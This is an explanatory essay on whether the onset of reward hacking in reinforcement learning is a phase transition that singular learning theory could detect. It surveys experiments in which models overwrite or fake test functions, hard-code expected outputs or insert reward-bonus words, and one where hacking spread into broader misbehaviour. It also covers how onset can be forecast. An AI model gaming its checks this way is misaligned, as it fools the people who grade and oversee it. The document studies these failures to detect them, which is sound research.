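# Is the onset of proxy exploitation a detectable phase transition in the loss landscape?

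## What is being asked, and what would count as a yes?

Reward hacking is a failure in machine learning in which a model earns a high score without doing the task that the score is meant to measure. It arises mostly in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts a task, a program or a person scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In some training runs, the model behaves well for a while and then shifts to reward hacking over a short period. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics founded by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, treats certain sudden changes in learning as phase transitions and ties them to the geometry of the function that training minimises. The question is whether the shift to reward hacking is a phase transition of this kind and, if so, whether existing tools could detect it. The answer depends on how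 "phase transition" and "detectable" are defined, since each has several meanings.

### A model that writes its own tests

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained two small versions of the language model Qwen3 on 992 programming problems from LeetCode, a website of coding exercises. The prompt for each problem mentions that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution, but it never shows that function. A model can solve the problem, or it can write its own run_tests() that passes any program, and the grader will then run that function. The reward is half a point for code that compiles, plus three points if the code passes either the real tests or the model's own, so a model can earn 3.5 points either way.

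That score is the proxy reward, the number that training pushes up. The true reward is what the designers want, in this case a program that passes the real tests. Writing a program that solves the problem is the intended solution, and writing a permissive run_tests() is an exploit.

The model is a policy, meaning a rule that gives every possible answer a probability, and training changes those probabilities. By default, the model writes 16 attempts at each of 16 problems per step, and the algorithm compares each attempt with the others on the same problem. Suppose 15 attempts compile but fail, earning 0.5 points each, while one contains a permissive run_tests() and earns 3.5. That attempt's score is almost four standard deviations above the group's mean, so the update makes answers like it more probable. The update would have reinforced a correct solution in its place exactly as strongly.

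Deng and colleagues define the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the attempts are hacks. Both the threshold of half and the definition of a hack are conventions. Deng and colleagues count failed attempts at tampering, and also correct programs that come with a sabotaged run_tests(). Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, use a narrower definition. Their models must combine given numbers to reach a target, and can edit both the file that states the problem and the file that tests the answer. An attempt counts as a hack only if the tests pass and the arithmetic is wrong. The two definitions could put the onset of hacking at different steps in the same run. Of eight off-the-shelf models that Khalifa and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning, only two learned to hack, so some runs have no onset.

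The geometry enters through regret, the gap between the best achievable reward and the reward that the current policy can expect. Write w for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, define regret as

G(w) = R_max − R(w),

where R(w) is the expected reward of the policy with parameters w, and R_max is the highest value that any setting of the parameters reaches. Picture G as the height of a surface over the space of all parameters. That surface is the loss landscape. Training moves downhill on it, roughly, and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the parameters) marks one point on the way.

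### Four things that go by the name of phase transition

In the loosest sense, a phase transition is a steep stretch in a curve of behaviour against training time. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, call this a dynamical transition, in which the loss sits on a plateau, drops suddenly and settles on another. Work on reward hacking often uses "phase" in this descriptive sense. For example, Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, divide the training of coding models into three phases, the last of which is a return to hacking after a period of legitimate solving. They trace the return to a shortage of reward for correct solutions, and they can bring it forward by capping how many correct attempts count in each update. None of these findings depends on the shape of the loss landscape. To show a dynamical transition,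 one would log the share of exploits at every step of repeated runs and find a rise that is short compared with the flat periods around it.

"Phase transition" can also refer to a change that appears as models get larger. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, use it for a capability threshold past which behaviour changes and true reward falls sharply. A model's size stays fixed during training, so such a threshold has no moment of onset within a run. The evidence for it would be a sharp fall in true reward between two adjacent sizes in a series of separately trained models that differ only in size.

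A Bayesian phase transition is a change in the posterior, a probability distribution over parameters that favours those with low loss on the data seen so far, and it involves no training run. As the amount of data grows, most of the posterior's weight can jump from one region of parameter space to another at a critical sample size, because the second region now has the lower free energy (minus the logarithm of a region's unnormalised weight). Chen and colleagues stress that this kind of transition has an exact definition, while the formal status of the dynamical kind has stayed "elusive". They conjecture that a Bayesian transition underlies each dynamical one, which they call the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. Elliott and colleagues, who extend the theory to reinforcement learning, still list the exact relation between the posterior and gradient training as an open problem. To show a Bayesian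 transition to an exploit, one would sample the posterior at increasing amounts of data and find that its weight moves from the region of the intended solution to the region of the exploit around one sample size.

Physicists use a stricter definition. Hohm (2026), in *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks*, defines a phase transition as a discontinuity in a quantity such as the free energy or its derivatives, and points out that no finite system of the standard kind has one, because all its curves are smooth. Discontinuities can arise only in the limit of infinitely many parts. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, explain why in a form that also applies to learning. Suppose two competing solutions differ by a small amount d in a suitable objective function, and Λ is a number that grows with the size of the system. The better solution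 then outweighs the worse by a factor of exp(Λd). With d = 0.01 and Λ = 100, that factor is about 2.7, and the system is a mixture of the two. With Λ = 10,000, it exceeds 10^43, and a small change that reverses the sign of d switches the system almost entirely from one solution to the other. A rapid change that stays smooth even in the infinite limit is a crossover, which is not strictly a phase transition. A yes under this definition would require evidence that the change sharpens towards a true jump or kink as systems get larger.

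In the strict physical sense, only an infinite system can have a phase transition, so the answer would be no for any network, without an experiment. That seems to settle the question too easily. A bucket of water is also finite, as Hohm remarks, yet it freezes at such a sharply defined temperature that we still call freezing a transition. But a bucket holds some 10^25 molecules close to thermal equilibrium, and deep learning operates far from equilibrium. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) repeats this caution from Bahri and colleagues, who regard "phase transition" in deep learning as a metaphor for a change of regime. The version of the question worth asking lies between the metaphor and the strict definition: when the share of exploits rises sharply during training, does a Bayesian phase transition underlie the rise?

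### Afterwards, as it happens, or in advance

"Detectable" can also mean several things. In the weakest sense, it means that someone with the complete record of a run can point to the onset. Even that takes some care, because judging noisy curves by eye is not reproducible. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) dates onsets from two smoothed signals: the gap between the proxy reward and a clean reward, and the presence of shortcuts in high-scoring outputs. The procedure finds the earliest step at which both signals pass their thresholds, repeats this for 12 pairs of thresholds, and takes the most frequent result. In a blind audit, five of the researchers judged whether shortcuts were visible around the resulting dates, to assess how well they agreed. These dates are a good standard for testing other detectors, but the procedure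 can't serve as an alarm because it needs a clean reward, which real training usually lacks.

A detector that catches the onset as it happens may use only what is available up to the current step, and it must not raise alarms during ordinary learning. Pan and colleagues set the task this way, asking for a method that detects when true reward starts to fall and has a low rate of false positives.

In the strongest sense, "detectable" means that onset can be predicted in advance, and a method that doesn't use geometry has already had some success at this. Deng and colleagues built a simulator that tracks only the probabilities of correct, hacking and other answers on each problem, with no access to the model's parameters. They fitted it to ten training runs of the smaller Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) and used it to forecast onset in the larger one (4 billion) under eight training recipes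 it had not been fitted to. Its forecasts of the typical onset were off by 11.3% on average. Forecasts from five real runs of the same recipe were off by 23.5%, because onset varies so much between repeated runs. One of the eight recipes contributes an error of exactly zero to both averages, perhaps because its runs never reached onset and the final step was recorded as the onset for all of them. Without that recipe, the simulator's average error is about 13%, which is still good. Anyone who proposes a geometric early warning should compare it with this simulator.

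Whether the landscape can give any warning depends on the type of transition. In a second-order transition, the new behaviour grows continuously from zero. Lavie and colleagues explain that the landscape flattens beforehand in the direction of the coming change and that fluctuations in that direction grow, which provides a measurable warning. In a first-order transition, the system jumps between two separate solutions, and the old one can remain stable right up to the jump, so there may be no gradual warning. Their example shows that a small change to the model can change the type of transition. They studied a small attention layer, the component of a language model that draws information from other positions in a text, on the task of copying the previous symbol. With the standard softmax form of attention, a first-order jump occurs at about 300 training examples. A simplified linear form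 has a second-order transition to a cruder strategy, followed by a crossover to copying.

A posterior that jumps between two separate regions, one for the intended solution and one for the exploit, looks much more like the first-order case. So the better the switch to an exploit fits the theory, the less advance warning the theory gives us reason to expect, which makes a yes on every count harder to reach. It would still be possible to detect the switch as it happens.

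### Which landscape?

A loss landscape depends on the reward and the distribution of tasks as well as the model. Elliott and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese in a grid and varied how often the cheese lay in the top-left corner. Each frequency gives a different regret function for the same network, so they recommend using a single fixed function to compare models trained under different settings. In the coding runs of Deng and colleagues, some recipes present easy problems first, so the mix of problems behind each update changes during training. All the runs also include a small penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so the surface that training descends differs slightly from the proxy regret.

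The choice of reward matters most. The table below applies the reward rule of Deng and colleagues to three invented policies whose code always compiles. True reward is the share of problems a policy solves. The figures assume that some parameter setting would solve every problem.

| Policy | Proxy reward | Proxy regret | True reward | True regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves 30% of problems, never tampers | 1.4 | 2.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
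| Always tampers, solves nothing | 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Solves every problem, never tampers | 3.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Training can move from the first policy to either of the other two, and both moves lower the proxy loss from 2.1 to 0. The moves differ only on the true landscape, where one of them goes uphill. Training follows the proxy landscape, and in most real projects nobody can compute the true one.

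Any geometric measurement that engineers could make during ordinary training would be made on the proxy regret. It could show that the model had moved from one solution to another, but not, by itself, that the move was bad. The shape of the landscape around the two solutions might still distinguish them, because points with the same regret can differ in degeneracy, meaning the number of directions in which the parameters can change while the regret barely rises. The local learning coefficient (LLC), the theory's measure of complexity, quantifies this. Exploits may have a typical shape that honest solutions lack, but the definitions don't guarantee it.

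### What a yes requires

A yes to the question in the title combines four claims, each of which could fail while others hold.

1. The onset is abrupt. In repeated runs, exploits go from rare to common in a window that is short compared with the training before it.
2. The abruptness comes from the geometry of the landscape. The model leaves one region of parameter space for another, and the regret and degeneracy of the two regions explain why it does so when it does. A steep curve is not enough to establish this, because any behaviour that feeds on its own success can produce one.
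3. The available estimator can pick it up. Estimates of the LLC at successive checkpoints change at the onset by more than their own noise.
4. The change is distinguishable from benign learning. A model that suddenly works out how to solve the problems also moves to a new region of lower proxy regret, and a useful signal would have to look different in that case.

Someone who only wants a working alarm could do without the second claim, since a number that reliably moved at the onset of hacking and at no other time would be useful whatever caused it. They would still need the fourth, because without it the alarm would also go off whenever the model got better at the intended task.

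## How sudden is the onset of exploitation?

A record of behaviour is enough to check whether exploits go from rare to common in a short window, without any theory of loss landscapes. Several groups have published such records. Some experiments show a sudden jump and others a gradual increase, and some of the best-known jumps occur between models of different sizes rather than during training.

### Jumps between model sizes

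In 2022, Pan and colleagues studied reward hacking in four simulated environments: a highway network, a city's response to COVID, a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine faulty proxy rewards for these environments. Some gave one of the designers' aims the wrong weight, some replaced an aim with a different quantity, and some measured the right quantity over too small an area. They trained networks of many sizes on each proxy, varying the number of parameters by two to four orders of magnitude, and scored them by the true reward. In five of the nine cases, larger networks earned less true reward. In four of those five, true reward dropped sharply at a particular network size, and the networks' behavior changed as well.

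One of the four involves cars joining a highway from a ramp. The network controls the acceleration of a few cars, while a standard model of human driving controls the rest. The designers want a short average commute, but the proxy is average speed. Small networks merge their cars, which slows the other traffic slightly. Larger networks keep their cars stopped on the ramp. The cars on the highway far outnumber those on the ramp and no longer have to slow down, so average speed rises. The average commute also gets longer, because the passengers on the ramp are stuck. The change may be so sharp partly because a car either merges or doesn't.

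Each of these data points is a separately trained network, and a large network could have gradually learned to block the ramp over thousands of updates. Pan and colleagues varied training time only in Riverraid, with a proxy that penalised jerky movement too little. True reward rose with the proxy at first, then declined as training continued. When they compared networks of different sizes, they found no harm from what appears to be the same proxy, so a threshold in size is poor evidence about how exploitation develops during training.

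### A smooth rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found no jump. They studied reward models, which are networks trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the true reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained language models to score well on the smaller reward models and tracked the true reward.

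They plotted it against the distance from the starting model. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the trained model's answers, of the logarithm of how much more probable each answer has become. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true reward from reinforcement learning followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. They also tried best-of-n sampling, in which nobody trains the language model and the proxy just picks the highest-scoring of n answers. There the fit was R(d) = d(α − βd). They had arrived at that formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it still held when they went up to 60,000.

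The reinforcement learning curve declines gently after its peak at d* = exp(α/β − 1). At k times that distance, the share of the peak gain that remains is k(1 − ln k), whatever the values of α and β. That leaves 89% of the gain at 1.5 times the peak distance, 61% at twice the distance, and none at about 2.7 times. The curve against training time should look much the same, because Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence grows roughly as the square of the number of training steps, which makes d roughly proportional to steps. They also compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. Both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with no sign of size thresholds like those in the traffic simulation, although two sizes are limited evidence.

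Later work also found a smooth hump. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fit about as well. The evidence for the hump is therefore stronger than the evidence for the logarithm in the formula.

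Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how the limit depends on the amount of preference data. In their model, a policy that may move a KL divergence of K from its starting point, guided by M comparisons, can gain at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of true reward among answers and p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. This ceiling does have a corner, at K = log(1 + 2pM). Beyond it, further optimisation can't raise the ceiling, but the ceiling goes flat and does not fall. The corner also moves slowly, since ten times as much data raises the useful K by only about 2.3. With a 70-billion-parameter model supplying the true reward and up to 300,000 comparisons, their square-root-of-logarithm law explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

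### Take-off on a single trick

The onset looks quite different in experiments where the exploit is one definite act. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a company's research post, describes one of the simplest versions. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters writes short texts under constraints such as "use no commas", and part of its reward is a bonus for using a particular word, such as "silver", that the prompt never mentions. The word has nothing to do with the task, so a program can count exploits without any judgement. In the runs where the model learned the exploit, the share of texts containing the word stayed near zero at first, climbed to about half over roughly 20 training steps, and then stayed high. It reached half between steps 38 and 77, depending on how the rest of the reward worked. A 20-step climb after a wait of perhaps 20 to 60 steps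 is quick, but it's hardly a discontinuity.

The company also tried different bonus words in stories about an ancient forest:

| Bonus word | Stories with the word before training | Steps until half have it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

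Rarity delayed the exploit but did not prevent it. The exact relation is less certain at the rare end than it appears in the table. Every percentage is a multiple of 1/640, which suggests a sample of 640 stories. If so, "Tuesday" appeared once, "copper" twice and "ocean" three times.

The difficulty of the honest task also mattered. With "silver" as the bonus word, the exploit took hold soonest, at step 38, when the model had to meet every constraint to earn any task reward and almost never did. It took hold at step 47 when the task was trivially easy, and at step 77 when the model could keep improving on seven constraints. *From Rebound to Remedy* describes something similar in coding. Given easier problems, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never returned to hacking, while a Llama model that solved fewer of them did.

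Khalifa and colleagues found that hacking rose steeply, slowly or barely at all depending on the model, even with the same loophole and training procedure. They fine-tuned the models that had not learned to hack their arithmetic puzzles on about 15,600 solutions written by a stronger model, 1.2% of which were hacks, then repeated the same reinforcement learning. Most of the models began to hack within 100 steps. Two of them, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, peaked at 80% to 90%, though the Qwen3 models took longer to get there. Two smaller models stayed below 20%, and Llama 3.1-8B stayed near zero. The published curves are rolling averages, which make any sharp step look more gradual than it was.

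The onset of exploitation may mark a change in the model that extends well beyond the exploit. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a model knowledge of possible hacks, through synthetic documents or its prompt, and then trained it on vulnerable coding tasks from Anthropic's own training. As the model learned to hack, it also began to behave badly in tests unrelated to those tasks. But the two behaviours could rise together without a single internal reorganisation producing both. Because the model already knew about the hacks, the timing of onset in this experiment is weak evidence of how long a model takes to discover one.

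### What the halfway mark captures

Deng and colleagues define onset as the step at which exploitation reaches 50%, which doesn't measure how abruptly it rises. A run that climbs evenly from zero to 60% over 200 steps and one that jumps from zero to 60% at step 167 both have their onset at step 167. Comparing abruptness would also require a measure of width, such as the number of steps between 10% and 90%. The closest such measure in these experiments is Prime Intellect's 20-step climb.

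Some runs hack often but never reach the halfway mark, so they have no onset under the halfway rule. Khalifa and colleagues varied the share of hacks in a fixed set of 2,000 fine-tuning examples. Hacking rose earlier when the share was larger, but with 5% hacks, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B levelled off with exploits in about 40% of its attempts. With 10% or 20% hacks, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and Qwen2.5-3B settled between roughly 45% and 52%, where noise could decide whether a run counts as having an onset.

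The choice of denominator can also change the date of onset. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), models trained for 20 rounds on 16 responses each. The share of responses that passed the tests rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%, and all five repeats moved the same way. The paper reports a "hacked share" of 56.2% at the start and 97.8% at the end, which matches the share of wrong answers among the responses that passed. As a share of all responses, hacks rose from 39% to about 97%. If onset is the point where hacks exceed half, it came before training by the first measure and during training by the second.

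Failed attempts make the onset hardest to date. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, the model rewrites the tests in a large fraction of attempts from the first step, but its code fails even the tests it has written. Between about steps 10 and 25, it mostly stops rewriting them. After that it starts again, this time replacing the checks with print statements that can't fail, and this works. The pattern held in five repeats for each of two models. Counting failed attempts could put the onset near the beginning of training, while counting only successes puts it after step 25. The late rise is arguably the onset of a new exploit rather than the return of the old one.

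### Dates that vary, and a simulator that predicts them

By far the largest record comes from Deng and colleagues, released in October 2026. It covers more than 19 million attempts from 325 training runs under 33 recipes, each a combination of starting model, problem order and training settings. In 305 of the runs, the loophole lets the model supply its own run_tests(). In the other 20, the prompt shows a few example tests and asks for the most minimalist code possible, and the reward accepts anything that passes those examples. A hack in this setting passes every visible example and none of the hidden tests. One answer to a problem about colouring a grid returned 580986 for a 5 × 5 grid, hard-coded two more cases, and returned 0 for every other grid.

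The onset can vary widely between runs of the same recipe. Deng and colleagues ran each of eight recipes ten times with the larger model and used the median onset of five runs to predict the median of the other five. For the recipe that puts easy problems first, the prediction was off by 9% on average. For the recipe that saves the most hackable problems for last, it was off by 45%. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, which also trained a Qwen3 model that could overwrite its tests, reports variability between runs as a difficulty too. If every run jumps but at a different step, a published plot of their average will show a gentle slope.

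Deng and colleagues found that a model with a higher initial hacking rate can take substantially longer to reach the onset. For Prime Intellect's bonus words, a higher initial rate did go with an earlier onset fairly consistently, but there the model and the task stayed the same and only the word changed. The loophole with visible examples suggests a reason for the difference. At first, most of the answers that passed only the examples were ordinary wrong algorithms. Deliberately hard-coded answers were much rarer, but they came to dominate. Copying expected outputs works on nearly all problems, whereas a wrong algorithm that happens to fit the examples helps with only one.

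The timing of the onset also depends on the training recipe. Sampling more attempts per problem can make exploitation start earlier, presumably because the model is more likely to find a rare hack and be rewarded for it. Starting with easy problems also tended to make it start earlier, perhaps because this leaves more of the hard problems for late in training, when correct answers are scarce.

Deng and colleagues' simulator takes its starting probabilities for each problem from answers the model generated before training. It then repeats four operations.

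1. It draws imaginary attempts at the problems that the recipe schedules for that step, according to the current probabilities.
2. It scores each attempt against the others on the same problem, as the real algorithm does.
3. It uses these scores to shift the log-odds of correct answers and of hacks, on every problem and not only on those just attempted. One part of the shift scales up or down whatever change has built up so far, and another part adds a new push. Fitted numbers determine how strongly each problem influences the others.
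4. It converts the log-odds back into probabilities and moves on to the next step.

A hundred such simulations give a spread of onset times for a recipe that nobody has run. Although the simulator was fitted to ten runs of a single recipe, its average error in the typical onset was 11.3%, and it ranked the eight test recipes well. Its rank correlation with the real order was 0.85, against 0.67 for forecasts from five real runs of each recipe. It was only slightly better than real runs at forecasting unusually early onsets, with a loss of 0.079 against 0.083 for the step by which a fifth of the runs have begun to hack. The simulator was still accurate enough to help choose the order of training problems. Four orders that the researchers designed and picked with its help reached onset 96.6% later, on average, than four standard orders.

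The timing of the onset can be forecast without the parameters, so timing alone is not evidence about the geometry of the loss landscape. The cause could still be geometric, because parameters determine behaviour and a summary of behaviour can predict well whatever the underlying cause.

### What separates a jump from a slide

In the abrupt cases, a single act, such as overwriting a test function or inserting the word "silver", earns full reward or a fixed bonus on every problem. Each attempt either includes the act or doesn't. In the gradual cases, a learned reward model is slightly wrong about a great many answers. A policy can exploit those errors a little at a time, so no particular answer marks when exploitation began.

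How suddenly hacking begins seems to depend as much on how many problems the exploit works on as on whether it is all-or-nothing. In most of the runs by Deng and colleagues, training cycles through 992 problems at 16 per step, so a full pass takes 62 steps. The larger model's runs averaged 193 steps, so each problem came up about three times. If a hack is rare at first, most problems won't produce any examples of it to reinforce in three visits. Hacking can only take over in that time if a reward on one problem makes hacks more likely on the others. By contrast, EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, on which Qwen models learned to hack very slowly unless the researchers explicitly asked them to look for hacks. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen3 models don't readily carry a general tendency to hack from one problem to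 the next. Models from the same family learned to use the run_tests() loophole within a couple of hundred steps, so the difference probably lies in the exploits. A model has to generalise much less to learn one exploit that works on every problem than to learn 26 that each work on only some.

This also changes how to read the smooth curves of Gao and colleagues, which are averages over many prompts. A policy could switch abruptly on each prompt but at different times, and the average would still change gradually. The curves in coding may be steep because the switch happens on nearly all problems at once. To separate these explanations, one could train the same model twice on the same problems, once with an exploit that works on all of them and once with many exploits that each work on a few, and record the share of hacks on each problem. Existing comparisons change the model, the task and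 the kind of reward all at once.

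## How does singular learning theory describe a phase transition?

Singular learning theory describes an idealised learner that never settles on one setting of its parameters. The learner starts from a prior, a probability distribution over all settings before it has seen any data. After n examples, its posterior gives each setting w a weight proportional to

φ(w) exp(−n L_n(w)).

Here φ is the prior and L_n(w) is the loss, which is the negative log probability that the model assigns to the right answer, averaged over the n examples. Each new example shifts weight towards parameter settings with lower loss.

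### Why the bell curve fails

A Bayesian phase transition is a jump of posterior weight from one region to another. In the textbook result for regular models, no such jump occurs. As n grows, the posterior becomes a bell curve around the single best setting, and it stays there while its width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. A model is regular if different settings always give different predictions and a small step in any direction changes the predictions at a rate above zero. A model that fails either condition is singular.

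Neural networks are singular. For example, suppose a network with two parameters, u and v, outputs uvx for an input x, and the right output is always 0. The network is perfect whenever u = 0 or v = 0, so its best settings form two crossing lines, which a bell curve around one point describes poorly. Large networks have this kind of freedom in many places. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) gives a common case: if all the weights leading out of a neuron are zero, the weights leading into it can take any values without affecting the output.

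*A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning* (2026) argues that such effects do not fade as one kind of network gets larger, contrary to what many people assume. It proves that two ways of training a network with a single hidden layer have learning curves (error plotted against the number of examples) that stay fundamentally different even when that layer is very wide.

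### Volume instead of curvature

Since the best settings may form lines or surfaces, it makes more sense to measure how much room there is around them. Take a setting w* that has the lowest loss in its neighbourhood, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss exceeds that of w* by less than ε. Watanabe proved that, as ε shrinks to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC), and the whole number m is its multiplicity. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted Watanabe's result, originally about the whole parameter space, to the neighbourhood of a single solution. In a regular model with d parameters, λ is always d/2. In a singular model, it is usually lower.

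A few small cases show how this works. Each parameter runs from −1 to 1.

| Excess loss | Volume V(ε) | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1 |
| w⁴ | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 1 |
| 0 (an unused parameter) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| u² + v² | πε | 1 | 1 |
| u²v² | 4ε^(1/2) + 2ε^(1/2) log(1/ε) | 1/2 | 2 |

The last row is the network that outputs uvx, with squared error as the loss and inputs of average square 1. We can find its volume by fixing u and working out which values of v keep u²v² below ε. If |u| is less than √ε, every v works, and this strip has area 4√ε. For larger |u|, |v| must stay below √ε/|u|, and adding up those lengths gives the logarithm. At ε = 0.0001, the region has an area of about 0.22, compared with 0.0003 for the regular loss u² + v². Both models have two parameters, but the singular one has about 700 times as much area near its lowest-loss parameters.

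When m is 1, halving ε divides the volume by 2^λ. Lau and colleagues therefore describe λ as the number of extra bits needed to halve an error that is already small. A solution with a low λ is simple in the sense that it takes little precision to specify.

A minimum is more commonly described by its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures curvature. Every second derivative is zero at the minimum of w⁴, for an unused parameter, and at the centre of the cross, so the Hessian doesn't distinguish these three cases, although their coefficients λ are 1/4, 0 and 1/2. Curvature also depends on the choice of units. If we write w = 10s, the loss w² becomes 100s² and its curvature goes up a hundredfold, but λ stays at 1/2. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, stress that λ stays the same under any smooth,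 reversible change of parameters, while most measures of flatness based on the Hessian do not.

Mathematicians have exact values of λ for only a few families of networks. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) lists deep linear networks and some networks with one hidden layer. Many others have only upper bounds. Cullen and colleagues calculated λ for networks with one hidden layer whose neurons square their input. With d inputs, p outputs and K hidden neurons, a typical solution has λ = K(d + p − 1)/2, as long as K isn't too large. The formula subtracts 1 from each neuron's d + p weights because scaling up the incoming weights and scaling down the outgoing ones can leave the output unchanged. A solution that uses fewer neurons has a lower λ. For the networks used in practice, researchers have to estimate λ by sampling weights around a checkpoint.

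### When the posterior switches

The total posterior weight of a region is the integral of φ(w) exp(−n L_n(w)) over it, and its free energy F is minus the logarithm of that integral. A rough argument connects F to λ. A setting whose loss is 1/n above the region's minimum L keeps a fraction 1/e of the weight it would have at the minimum, while settings far above that level keep almost none. So the region's weight is roughly exp(−nL) times the volume V(1/n). Taking minus the logarithm gives Watanabe's free energy formula:

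F ≈ nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + constant.

Watanabe proved the formula for models that meet certain conditions, chiefly that the loss is a very smooth (analytic) function of the parameters. For example, if the excess loss is w², the integral of exp(−nw²) is √(π/n), so its contribution to F is ½ log n minus a constant, which matches the formula. Elliott and colleagues proved a counterpart for reinforcement learning, with regret in place of loss and attempts at the task in place of examples.

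The first term penalizes errors and grows in proportion to n, while the second penalizes complexity and grows only with log n. A simple but inaccurate region can therefore have the lowest free energy when data are scarce but not once n is large enough. According to *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025), the region with the lowest free energy holds nearly all the weight, because every other region's share shrinks exponentially with the gap between its free energy and the lowest.

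Let region A have the higher loss and region B the higher λ. Ignoring the smaller terms, their free energies are equal when n(L_A − L_B) = (λ_B − λ_A) log n, so the critical sample size n* satisfies

n*/log n* = (λ_B − λ_A)/(L_A − L_B).

If λ is 30 in A and 50 in B, and B's loss is lower by 0.01, the right-hand side is 20/0.01 = 2,000, which gives n* ≈ 19,800. The table shows the posterior switching from A to B. B's log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of B's weight to A's.

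| n | Gain from lower loss (0.01n) | Cost of complexity (20 log n) | B's log-odds | B's share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100.0 | 184.2 | −84.2 | almost 0 |
| 19,540 | 195.4 | 197.6 | −2.2 | 10% |
| 19,785 | 197.9 | 197.9 | 0 | 50% |
| 20,030 | 200.3 | 198.1 | 2.2 | 90% |
| 30,000 | 300.0 | 206.2 | 93.8 | almost 100% |

The odds move from 1:9 to 9:1 within about 490 examples, or 2.5% of n*. Neither region changes shape during the switch. A has the same loss and λ at 19,000 examples as at 21,000, and only the relative weight of loss and λ changes, so properties of A alone can't show that the switch is near.

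The switch takes about 4.4 / [(L_A − L_B) − (λ_B − λ_A)/n*] examples, where 4.4 is the change in log-odds from 1:9 to 9:1 and the denominator is the rate at which the log-odds change per example. Doubling both the loss gap and the difference in λ leaves n* the same but halves the number of examples the switch takes. For a given n*, transitions are therefore sharper between regions that differ more in complexity.

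If the two regions have the same loss, the terms proportional to n cancel and only complexity matters. The odds favouring the simpler region then grow as n raised to the difference in λ. If that difference is 20, doubling the data multiplies the odds by about a million.

Chen and colleagues tested the formula on a toy network with 18 parameters that compresses six inputs into two numbers and reconstructs them. The network represents each input as an arrow in the plane. In one solution, the six arrows point to the corners of a regular hexagon, and the only freedom left is to rotate the whole figure, so λ is 17/2 = 8.5. In another, five arrows form a pentagon and the network ignores the sixth input. This frees three more parameters and lowers λ to 7, but raises the loss from 0.048 to 0.069. The formula predicts that the posterior switches from the pentagon to the hexagon at 601 examples. Chen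 and colleagues sampled the posterior at increasing n, using ten data sets for each value, and saw the switch between 600 and 700.

This is good evidence that such transitions exist and that the formula can predict when they occur. But a Bayesian phase transition can be quite gradual. The difference in λ here is only 1.5, so by the calculation above the odds take about 240 examples, or 40% of n*, to go from 1:9 to 9:1.

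### What can move or remove a transition

Leaving out the constant at the end of the free energy formula moves the predicted switch in the toy network from 601 examples to about 445. The constant differs between the two solutions partly because the hexagon has larger weights, and the prior that Chen and colleagues chose gives large weights a lower probability. They could calculate the prior's contribution because they had exact descriptions of both solutions, which nobody has for a language model.

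In the invented example, a constant of 10 in A's favour would delay the switch by about 1,100 examples, more than twice the switch's width. A constant larger than 132 in B's favour would remove the switch, because the log-odds favour A by at most 132, at n = 2,000, so B would lead at every n.

The point at which the switch happens also depends on which examples are drawn, because the formula uses the loss on those examples, and the gap in loss between two regions varies from one data set to another. If the gap on single examples has a standard deviation of 0.1, the total over 19,800 examples has a standard deviation of about 14, enough to move the switch by roughly 1,500 examples in either direction. Averaging over many data sets would therefore make the switch look much smoother, even though it would still be sharp in each one.

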